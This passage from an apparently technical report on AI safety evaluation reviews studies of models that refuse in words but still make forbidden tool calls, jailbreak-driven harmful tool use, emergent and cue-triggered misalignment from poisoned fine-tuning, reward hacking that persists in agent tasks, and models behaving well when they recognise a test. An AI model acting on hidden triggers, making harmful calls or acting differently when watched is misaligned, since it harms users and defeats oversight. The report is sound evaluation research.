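The small positive shares are compatible with Aziz and colleagues' findings. Oppong and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts as a share of the English gap, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured how much the two groups' scores overlap. A gap a twentieth as wide as the English one can still separate the groups if the scores within each group vary very little.

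The negative shares are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that their score detected harm well above chance in every low-resource language they tested, including Amharic and Swahili. If harmful Amharic prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, a high score can't be a good sign of harm in Amharic.

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the two studies used different ones. Aziz and colleagues used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen. The main figures from Oppong and colleagues come from layer 16 for every model. This difference might explain the conflicting results for Amharic in Llama, but it probably doesn't explain the negative results for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen, since layers 15 and 16 are adjacent.

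For Qwen, the choice of direction is a more likely reason for the conflict. Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from ten languages pooled together, and removing it reduced Qwen's refusals more than removing one based on English alone. The studies also used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues add that the models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same prompts and layers, so part of the conflict remains unexplained.

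Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence on whether the models hold usable information about harm in low-resource languages, because they changed the activations and saw refusals change. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. They also report a case in which Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied in fluent Swahili, which fits the view that the models often recognise harm without acting on it. All the models in these two studies have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

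An assessor who argues for a shared cause therefore needs evidence that the model declines harmful requests in Yoruba as well as recognising them.

### What a clean English test supports

How well a safety result in English carries over to a related language depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 9.9 per cent of requests in English and on 8.5 to 10.6 per cent in Danish, Dutch, German, Norwegian and Swedish, which are all Germanic languages like English. Olmo-3-7B failed on 1.3 per cent of requests in English but on 13.2 to 31.7 per cent in the same five languages. A close relationship to English is therefore not enough reason to expect safety to carry over. Evidence that the safety training covered the language, or many languages, would be a better reason.

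Suppose a developer has no such evidence and uses the rough φ of 0.58. In the earlier example, where the assessor starts with a probability of 0.80 that each slice is safe, 300 clean English tests would raise the probability that the Portuguese slice is safe to about 0.91. About 90 clean tests in Portuguese would raise it by the same amount.

A clean English test gives very little evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in a distant language with little training data. If the model doesn't give harmful help in that language, the reason may be that it writes the language badly. A short test in the language itself would give more evidence. If a model fails on 15.7 per cent of Yoruba requests, as Olmo did, a test of 30 random requests has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

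A clean English test shows even less about harms specific to one culture, because the English requests may not include them. Joshi and colleagues distinguish these harms from general ones. A request for advice on robbing a house is harmful anywhere, but a joke about a particular ethnic group may mean little where that group is unknown. A model needs local knowledge to recognise culture-specific harms, and an English test may not check for that knowledge.

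Neuwinger and colleagues filled some of their translated templates with local groups, organisations and events. These versions were no harder overall than the ordinary translations, and most of the leading models failed on them less often. But the local terms changed which requests caused failures. When the wording around the blanks stayed the same, fewer than half of the requests that caused failures did so with both local and general terms, and roughly a quarter did so only with local terms.

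Some of that difference may have nothing to do with culture. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that testing only one set of terms per template missed about half of the templates that could cause a failure, so a second set of general terms would have exposed new failures too. Local terms can make a request more harmful than the English original, which makes the results harder to compare. Even so, a developer who only translates an English test will miss some of these failures. Finding them takes prompts that name the groups, events and slurs that local users would recognise.

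## Whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use

A model with access to an email account can help with fraud without writing anything to the user. It can make a *tool call*, a structured instruction that names a function, such as one that sends email, and gives the values to run it with. Other software then runs the function. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse in their written replies, but a written refusal doesn't stop an email the model has already sent.

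To find out whether refusals carry over, a researcher can give a model the same request twice, once in plain chat and once with tools attached. This keeps the topic and the intended harm the same. If the requests differed, a higher failure rate with tools might only mean that those requests were harder to recognise as harmful. The researcher can also see which requests the model refuses in chat but not with tools, and two separate failure rates wouldn't show that.

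### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured a related failure, in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. They ran their GAP benchmark in February 2026 on six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. The benchmark covers pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure, with four or five mock tools and seven harmful scenarios for each field. Most of the scenarios use a jailbreak, a trick for getting around safety training.

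In one condition, the models' standing instructions told them to check that every action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. In 219 of some 4,500 runs, about 5 per cent, the model refused in words but still made a forbidden call. Every model did this in some runs, and nearly half the cases came from the legal scenarios. Among runs that ended in a written refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude to 31.3 per cent for DeepSeek. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3 per cent of the runs in which it refused.

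Later papers describe the benchmark as a comparison of chat and tool use, but these figures don't show how well refusals carry over from chat, because the refusal and the call both come from the same run, with tools attached. Cartagena and Teixeira also scored only the last message, after all the calls had finished, so in some of the 219 cases the model may have looked up protected records and then declined to pass them on. That is less harmful than handing the records over, but the query would still have run.

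Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same split in seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model could fetch a web page relevant to a harmful request, and 33.6 per cent of the fetches came with a written refusal in the same turn. Testers who counted only tool calls would miss most of Mistral-7B's harmful answers. It fetched the page for 7.8 per cent of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2 per cent of them, mostly without using the tool.

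### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares chat with tool use. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Half of the requests are harmful, which gives 384 harmful triples per model. The study uses twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it asks for protected health data or leaves out a required approval.

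Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of the requests refused in chat on which the model makes an unsafe call when it has tools. With ordinary tool prompts, it ranged from 10 to 52 per cent. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat | Correlation across requests |
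|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% | 0.14 |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% | 0.06 |

Qwen's rate of unsafe tool calls was 54.4 per cent across all requests and 51.9 per cent on those it had refused in chat, a relative drop of only 5 per cent. Gemma's rate fell from 17.2 to 13.2 per cent, a relative drop of 23 per cent, and the drops for the other three models were in between. This comparison understates how informative refusals are, because the overall rate includes the refused requests. Compared with the rate on requests the model didn't refuse, the rate on refused requests was lower by between 16 per cent for Qwen and 52 per cent for Llama, in relative terms.

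The last column gives the correlation between refusing a request in chat and avoiding an unsafe call on it with tools. None of these models could have had a correlation of 1. For example, Qwen refused 75 per cent of requests in chat but made unsafe calls on 54 per cent, so some requests it refused in chat must have led to unsafe calls, and its correlation could not have exceeded 0.52. But the actual correlations for the five models, from 0.06 to 0.24, were still well below the highest possible values, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.88.

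Command-R has the lowest conditioned divergence partly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. A model that is bad at using tools can look safe, just as some models looked safe in languages they could barely write.

Llama's figures are doubtful. Its unsafe-call rate was 28.9 per cent in the main results, but in the paper's later experiments it was between 45 and 61 per cent even before the researchers changed anything inside the model. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference, so Llama's true divergence may be much higher than 22.9 per cent.

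### From single requests to whole slices

The correlations in the table measure whether one model handles the same requests safely in both settings. They don't estimate φ, the slice correlation in the two-slice model, which describes how strongly an assessor expects two whole slices to be safe or unsafe together. Suppose a model fails on 0.1 per cent of requests in chat and 0.1 per cent with tools, but never on the same ones. The correlation across requests is about zero, yet both slices are safe if the threshold is a 1 per cent failure rate. Now suppose the model fails on 0.5 per cent of requests in chat, and on those requests plus some others with tools, for a total of 2 per cent. The correlation is about 0.5, but only the chat slice is safe.

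When a model refuses every request in a chat test, the correlation between chat refusals and unsafe tool calls across those requests is undefined, because the chat results don't vary. Conditioned divergence, the rate of unsafe tool calls among requests refused in chat, is then the unsafe-call rate on the whole set.

Comparing many models gives a better idea of φ. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on requests from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models with tools. In chat, the models refused between 72.5 and 99.8 per cent of the requests. With tools and instructions to use them, they refused between 9.6 and 79.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell the most, from 94.1 to 9.6 per cent.

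A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two rates was about 0.14. In AIR-BENCH Live, the corresponding correlation for English and three other widely used languages was about 0.9. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but gpt-oss-20b, the only one that failed on less than 1 per cent of requests in chat, failed on about 21 per cent with tools.

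Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, reports an even sharper contrast. Two models broke no rules in simulated financial transactions when limited to text, but their violation rates reached 85 per cent when they had tools under the same prompts and policies.

Some of the gap could come from wording, because in the tests by Gupta and colleagues the tool prompts name a specific tool and the chat prompts don't. Rodríguez and colleagues dealt with this by keeping each request the same and changing only the instructions around it, one step at a time. Telling the model that it was an autonomous assistant had little consistent effect. Showing it the tools while still asking for an answer in prose caused between 35 and 88 per cent of the total drop in refusals. That condition also included a general instruction to use tools where possible, and without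 that instruction the share was 23 to 62 per cent. Telling the model to carry out the request with the tools accounted for the rest of the drop.

Naming the tool therefore can't be the whole explanation. Cartagena and Teixeira also compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that gave only a goal, and found a significant difference for only one of six models, GPT-5.2. The size of the gap between chat and tool use is less certain, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a grading model to identify refusals in chat but checked for calls to particular functions in the tool runs.

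### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked inside models to find out why refusals don't carry over. Much of this work starts from the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's activations that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Like the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues calculated, it is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A prompt's *refusal activation* is how far its activations lie along this direction.

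Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction from a model's activations suppressed refusals, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this only in part. Removing the direction lowered refusals of harmful chat requests in Command-R (from 68 to 33 per cent), Mistral (49 to 33) and Llama (71 to 59), but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. Adding it made Qwen refuse a third of harmless requests and Llama about a quarter, but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma. Command-R also refused more often, but half of its output was gibberish.

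This partial failure may be due more to the choice of layer than to a flaw in the original claim. Gupta and colleagues picked the layer where the two averages were furthest apart. Arditi and colleagues also required that removing the direction barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. At the layers Gupta and colleagues picked, only Command-R's direction passed that check. Other layers passed it in Qwen and Llama, so a different choice might have given clearer results there. None of the layers considered passed it in Mistral or Gemma.

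Though imperfect, this direction still gives some information about tool use. In four of the five models (all but Llama), refusal activation for harmful requests was lower with tools than in chat. Lower activation also predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. If one request led to an unsafe call and another didn't, the first had the lower refusal activation 76 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

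Gupta and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls or only predicts them. They ran each harmful request with tools but reset its refusal activation to the value from the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13 per cent of unsafe calls in Llama, 20 per cent in Mistral, 24 per cent in Qwen, 34 per cent in Command-R and 90 per cent in Gemma.

If the patch only restored the model's decision in chat, it would stop only the unsafe calls on requests the model had refused in chat, so these percentages should be compared with that share of unsafe calls rather than with 100. From the figures in the table, that share is about 72 per cent for Qwen, 49 per cent for Gemma and 35 per cent for Mistral. The percentage stopped was about a third of that share for Qwen and more than half of it for Mistral. For Gemma it was far above the share, so the patch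 must also have blocked calls on requests that Gemma had not refused in chat.

When an unsafe call was stopped, the model usually made no call at all. Only 3 to 9 per cent of unsafe calls turned into safe ones, and 80 to 96 per cent of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model uses a tool much more than how safely it uses one. It is also a poor safety control, because in Mistral and Llama, strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 per cent of the calls on harmless requests.

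Refusals in chat and safe behaviour with tools therefore share part of a mechanism, and training results also support this. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on written refusals of 80 harmful requests, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while at least 95 per cent of harmless requests still led to a call. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so a drop in harmful calls is weak evidence that those models became safer. Each model was trained only once, so these results are only preliminary evidence that training in chat can make tool use safer.

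Rodríguez and colleagues found that a harm direction calculated from chat prompts still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same harm score, models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially when the score was fairly low. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that in languages with little training data, models detected harm but often didn't refuse. These results suggest that a clean chat test is better evidence that a model with tools will recognise harmful requests than that it will refuse them.

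### Newer models and fuller agents

The rates in *Behavior Beyond Text* do not estimate how often deployed systems fail. The five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and none is close to the most capable models of 2026. The setup has no memory, no planning and no tools that run. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, and many of the prompts openly ask to get around a rule.

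Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested more recent models in more realistic systems. They gave the same 50 harmful chemistry requests, word for word, to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five scientific *harnesses*, the software and instructions that connect a model to its tools. They tried each request three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was harmful.

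GPT-5.2 failed on 2 per cent of the requests, both on its own and with the STELLA harness. The rate rose to 20 per cent with ChemToolAgent, 24 per cent with Biomni and 72 per cent with DrugAgent. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat "tool use" as a single group of inputs, because the same model can be about as safe with one harness as it is in chat and fail on most requests with another.

The increase was smaller in newer models. DrugAgent raised the failure rate of GPT-5.5 by 46 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6-Luna by 18, but none of the harnesses, including DrugAgent, raised GPT-6-Luna's. This is the best evidence so far that refusals can carry over from chat to an agent. But it covers only one model and 50 requests in one field, so the test could easily have missed an increase of a few percentage points. Lee and colleagues also graded the written answers and not the tool calls,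 so a model that refused in words while making a harmful call would have passed.

Researchers don't know which part of a harness causes the failures. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. So a developer can't predict from a new harness's design whether refusals will carry over to it.

For most models, then, an assessor has little reason to choose a high φ between chat and tool use. At φ = 0.2, even an assessor who was certain that chat is safe would raise the probability that tool use is safe only from 0.80 to 0.84. The starting figure of 0.80 is also hard to defend for tool use, given how many of these models failed.

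The developer would learn far more from a short test with the actual tools. If a model makes unsafe calls on 10 per cent of harmful requests, about the lowest rate that Gupta and colleagues found, a test of 30 random harmful requests has a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe call. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that coordinates them changes.

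## Unsafe behaviour that depends on a cue the test did not contain

A tester can list languages and sets of tools, but unsafe behaviour can also depend on a detail of the prompt that nobody thought to vary. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments with *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers named *emergent misalignment*. Examples listed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) include telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity.

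If one narrow fault spreads to every topic, a clean test on one topic is good evidence about the others. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight open-ended questions, which Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. At that rate, 30 independent tests would almost certainly expose the fault. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. At that lower rate, 30 tests would miss the fault about 16 per cent of the time.

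There is also some evidence of a shared cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad training data from four unrelated domains acted through the same small set of directions in a model's activations. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

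The spread is uneven, though. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets each and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Across the 104 resulting models, the score on the standard eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change in behaviour. But the models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions, while on average their rate of discriminatory answers rose 18 per cent of the way from its starting point to the maximum. The models trained on a set of flawed mathematics answers also scored zero, and their deception rose 31 per cent of the way to the maximum. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

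### Clean on ordinary questions, misaligned on fishing trips

Betley and colleagues found that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompt resembled a coding task. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found models that gave almost no misaligned answers without such a cue. They use the term for misaligned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

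In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The researchers then asked the models the eight standard questions 100 times each, in a generic form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. It gave misaligned answers 1.4 per cent of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party, 4.3 per cent when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The paper's main text gives a rate of zero on generic questions throughout, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several of them when only 10 per cent of the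 recipes were poisonous.

If the 800 generic answers were independent tests, a clean result would put GPT-4o's failure rate on generic questions below about 0.4 per cent. The answers come from only eight questions, so they support a weaker bound, and it wouldn't cover sea-themed questions anyway. Testing the model on a random sample of users' questions wouldn't help much either. Suppose that 1 per cent of those questions mention the sea and the model fails on 5 per cent of the ones that do. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 per cent, and a sample of 300 questions would have only about a 14 per cent chance of revealing a failure.

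In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Their cue was a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In it, they told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. They kept the questions the same.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding format |
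|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Other reminders of code, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour. Although the cue was narrow, when it was present the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to code.

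### Repairs that hide the problem

A developer who finds that a model is misaligned will usually try to correct it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.1 per cent on the standard questions and 0.41 per cent with the coding format. Misaligned answers were now so rare that even a tester who knew to use the coding format would need about 730 independent tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

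MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), as summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, found a larger gap in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The models had learned to cheat on their tasks to earn rewards, and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. The cue was the kind of work the model was doing, so a developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

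*Inoculation prompting* tries to prevent the problem during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary system prompts, but they did under "You are evil" and, to some degree, even under "You write secure code".

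Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained in this way also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code responded to them the same way.

A more extreme result came from a data set that taught GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler when a prompt used a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to prompts in that format. Other models were inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the inoculated model almost never gave its name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the instruction. Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!",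 models from some runs never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a clean test of one training run covers another run with the same data.

It is hard to tell by reading a prompt whether it will work as a cue. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five sets of bad advice. On average the models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation instruction. Across many other prompts, the rate of misaligned answers had a correlation of 0.67 with the prompt's similarity in meaning to that instruction, and of 0.89 with the similarity between the activations the prompt produced and those from training. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the correlation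 with activations was highest, so 0.89 may be an overestimate. If the result holds up, people who can see both the training data and the model's activations are best placed to spot a cue, and outside testers often have access to neither.

Inoculation instructions that give a cleaner test may also be stronger triggers. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani (2026) in which the instructions that suppressed misalignment best were also the strongest triggers when he put them back.

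### What reduced the effect

Conditional misalignment was weaker when a model learned from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction that asked for wrong answers. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

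Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation instruction fell from 18.4 per cent in an earlier experiment to 3.1 per cent. Most of that drop can't be due to the reasoning, because training on the new answers without it gave a rate of 6.3 per cent.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept a small set of good examples free of the inoculation instruction, paired them with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them often during training. In all six experiments, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation. On average, it still appeared more often than in models trained only on good examples, and the models still produced it when asked.

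Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, since models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, early stopping, too, may have hidden part of the problem. The version stopped early passed the ordinary test but behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early, did no worse under such prompts than a version trained on secure code.

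### Good examples that cause harm in another setting

All of these experiments used some bad training data, which a developer might hope to filter out. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, produced misalignment from data that was appropriate in its own setting. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of three topics: choosing farm animals by sex, sharing research data or open-source code, and factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs. They then asked the models about a related human setting where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing employees by sex or sharing the personal data of an app's users.

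These are the percentages of misaligned answers for Qwen3-8B:

| Questions | Before fine-tuning | After animal breeding | After data sharing | After dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | **29.2** | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | **15.3** | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | **17.0** |
| Standard eight questions | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
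| WildJailbreak (harmless requests) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The large increases are in the human setting paired with each training topic. The pattern was similar in the other models. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate on privacy questions rose from 2.4 to 13.0 per cent after training on dangerous acts. A general test can miss this kind of misalignment. After training on animal breeding, Qwen3-4B gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers to 34.4 per cent of the gender-equality questions.

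Bakman and colleagues wrote each test question to resemble a training example and then made the questions harder, so the high rates don't estimate how the models would respond to typical questions about gender or privacy. When the privacy questions were reworded, the rates fell but stayed well above the original models' rates.

The three kinds of misalignment also seem to have separate causes. Bakman and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for them in the models' activations, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment found very similar directions across data sets. An assessor therefore can't assume a high slice correlation just because fine-tuning caused all the failures.

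General safety training didn't reliably fix the privacy problem, even with four times as many safety examples as original training examples. Adding 50 good examples about users' privacy returned the problem to its original rate. But to choose those examples, the developer has to know that privacy is the setting at risk, and a clean general test doesn't show that.

### A clean test under three hypotheses

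Suppose that before testing a model, an assessor assigns a probability of 0.90 to it being safe everywhere, 0.07 to it being broadly unsafe, and 0.03 to it being unsafe only when a certain cue is present. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

Assume that a broadly unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of inputs and that no test prompt contains the cue. A model that is unsafe only under the cue will then pass every test, just as a safe one will. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities after n clean tests are proportional to 0.90, 0.07 × 0.99^n and 0.03:

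| Clean tests without the cue | Safe everywhere | Broadly unsafe | Unsafe only under a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.917 | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| 300 | 0.964 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| No limit | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 |

The assessor's confidence that the model is safe everywhere rises from 0.90 to 0.968. This is a real gain, because the test has ruled out the more likely way of being unsafe. But the probability that the model is unsafe only under a cue also rises slightly, from 0.030 to 0.032. However long the test, "safe everywhere" remains exactly 30 times as probable as "unsafe only under a cue". The cue-dependent case made up 30 per cent of the assessor's doubt at the start, and makes up about 90 per cent after 300 clean tests.

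This can happen even when the slice correlation is high. If prompts without the cue are one slice and prompts with the cue are another, the starting probabilities imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.82. The correlation comes from the chance that the model is broadly unsafe and would fail in both slices. A clean test removes that chance.

The result depends on the cue being absent from the test. If 1 per cent of the test prompts contained it, and the model failed on 22.3 per cent of those, 300 clean tests would lower the probability of a hidden problem from 0.030 to 0.017. If only 0.1 per cent contained it, the probability would still be 0.030. Some cues cannot appear in a test by chance, as when a model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

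An assessor should also use different starting probabilities for a model that has failed a test and been retrained to fix the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining has a 60 per cent chance of removing the fault, a 30 per cent chance of hiding it behind a cue and a 10 per cent chance of doing nothing. If the model then passes a long retest, the probability that it is safe everywhere is only 67 per cent, and the probability that it has a hidden fault is 33 per cent. The clean result is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that passed the first time.

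### Whether ordinary training produces hidden cues

One objection is that the researchers built most of these models to misbehave. They chose the bad data, often used a lot of it, and knew which cue to try. No careful developer would train a model on a set of recipes if a fifth of them were poisonous. Even deliberate attempts often fail to cause broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues used 13 data sets, none of which changed Qwen3.8-27B much, possibly because their training method altered too little of that model.

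Dubiński and colleagues accept that their experiments are small and artificial, but they argue that real training has the same ingredients. Developers combine data from many teams and outside suppliers, in different formats, and some of it may be flawed or poisoned. Tasks that a model can cheat on are one likely source of bad data. Good data will then outnumber the bad, which is when the researchers' models looked clean without the cue. Developers also use the repairs the researchers studied, and Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

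The reply makes hidden misalignment plausible in deployed models, but it doesn't show how common it is. The abstract of *Conditional misalignment* reports the effect when 5 per cent of the training data is insecure code, still far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident. The best evidence from realistic training comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that misalignment remained in agent tasks after it had disappeared from chat. They also report that inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in their setting, though they tested the models without the inoculation instruction.

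An assessor therefore has good reason to give the hidden case some probability, but little basis for choosing 0.03 over 0.003 or 0.1. Knowing what was in the training data would help more than another clean test of the same kind. A developer who knows that the data included flawed code can put the test questions in a coding format. If the model then fails as often as GPT-4o did, 30 tests will almost certainly reveal the unsafe behaviour. An outside tester who doesn't know about the flawed code has to guess the cue or search for it.

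## From test prompts to deployment traffic

A developer can test many languages, attach the real tools and try every cue they can think of, and still have prompts that differ greatly from what users send. Users make some kinds of request far more often than testers do, and some that no tester thought of. If only the frequencies differ, the developer can correct for this by weighting the test results for each kind of request by its share of user traffic.

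### Reweighting a test to match real use

*Reweighting* counts each test result by how much commoner its kind is in use than in the test. Suppose a test contains 200 requests about weapons and 100 about fraud, while 10 per cent of the harmful requests that users send concern weapons and 90 per cent concern fraud. Weapons requests make up 67 per cent of the test, so each of those results gets a weight of 10/67, or 0.15. Each fraud result gets a weight of 90/33, or 2.7. If the model fails on six weapons requests and two fraud requests, the failure rate in the test is 8/300, or 2.7 per cent, and the reweighted rate is

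(6 × 0.15 + 2 × 2.7) / 300 = 2.1%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same formula to a model's replies instead of its prompts. They note that it works only if the samples come from a source that can produce everything the target can. For a safety test, this means every kind of request users make must have some chance of appearing.

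After a clean test there is nothing to reweight, because zero failures multiplied by any weights still give zero. The developer needs an upper bound instead. Let W be the largest weight, so that no kind of request is more than W times commoner in use than in the test, and let u be the share of use that the test doesn't cover. Then

deployment rate ≤ W × test rate + u.

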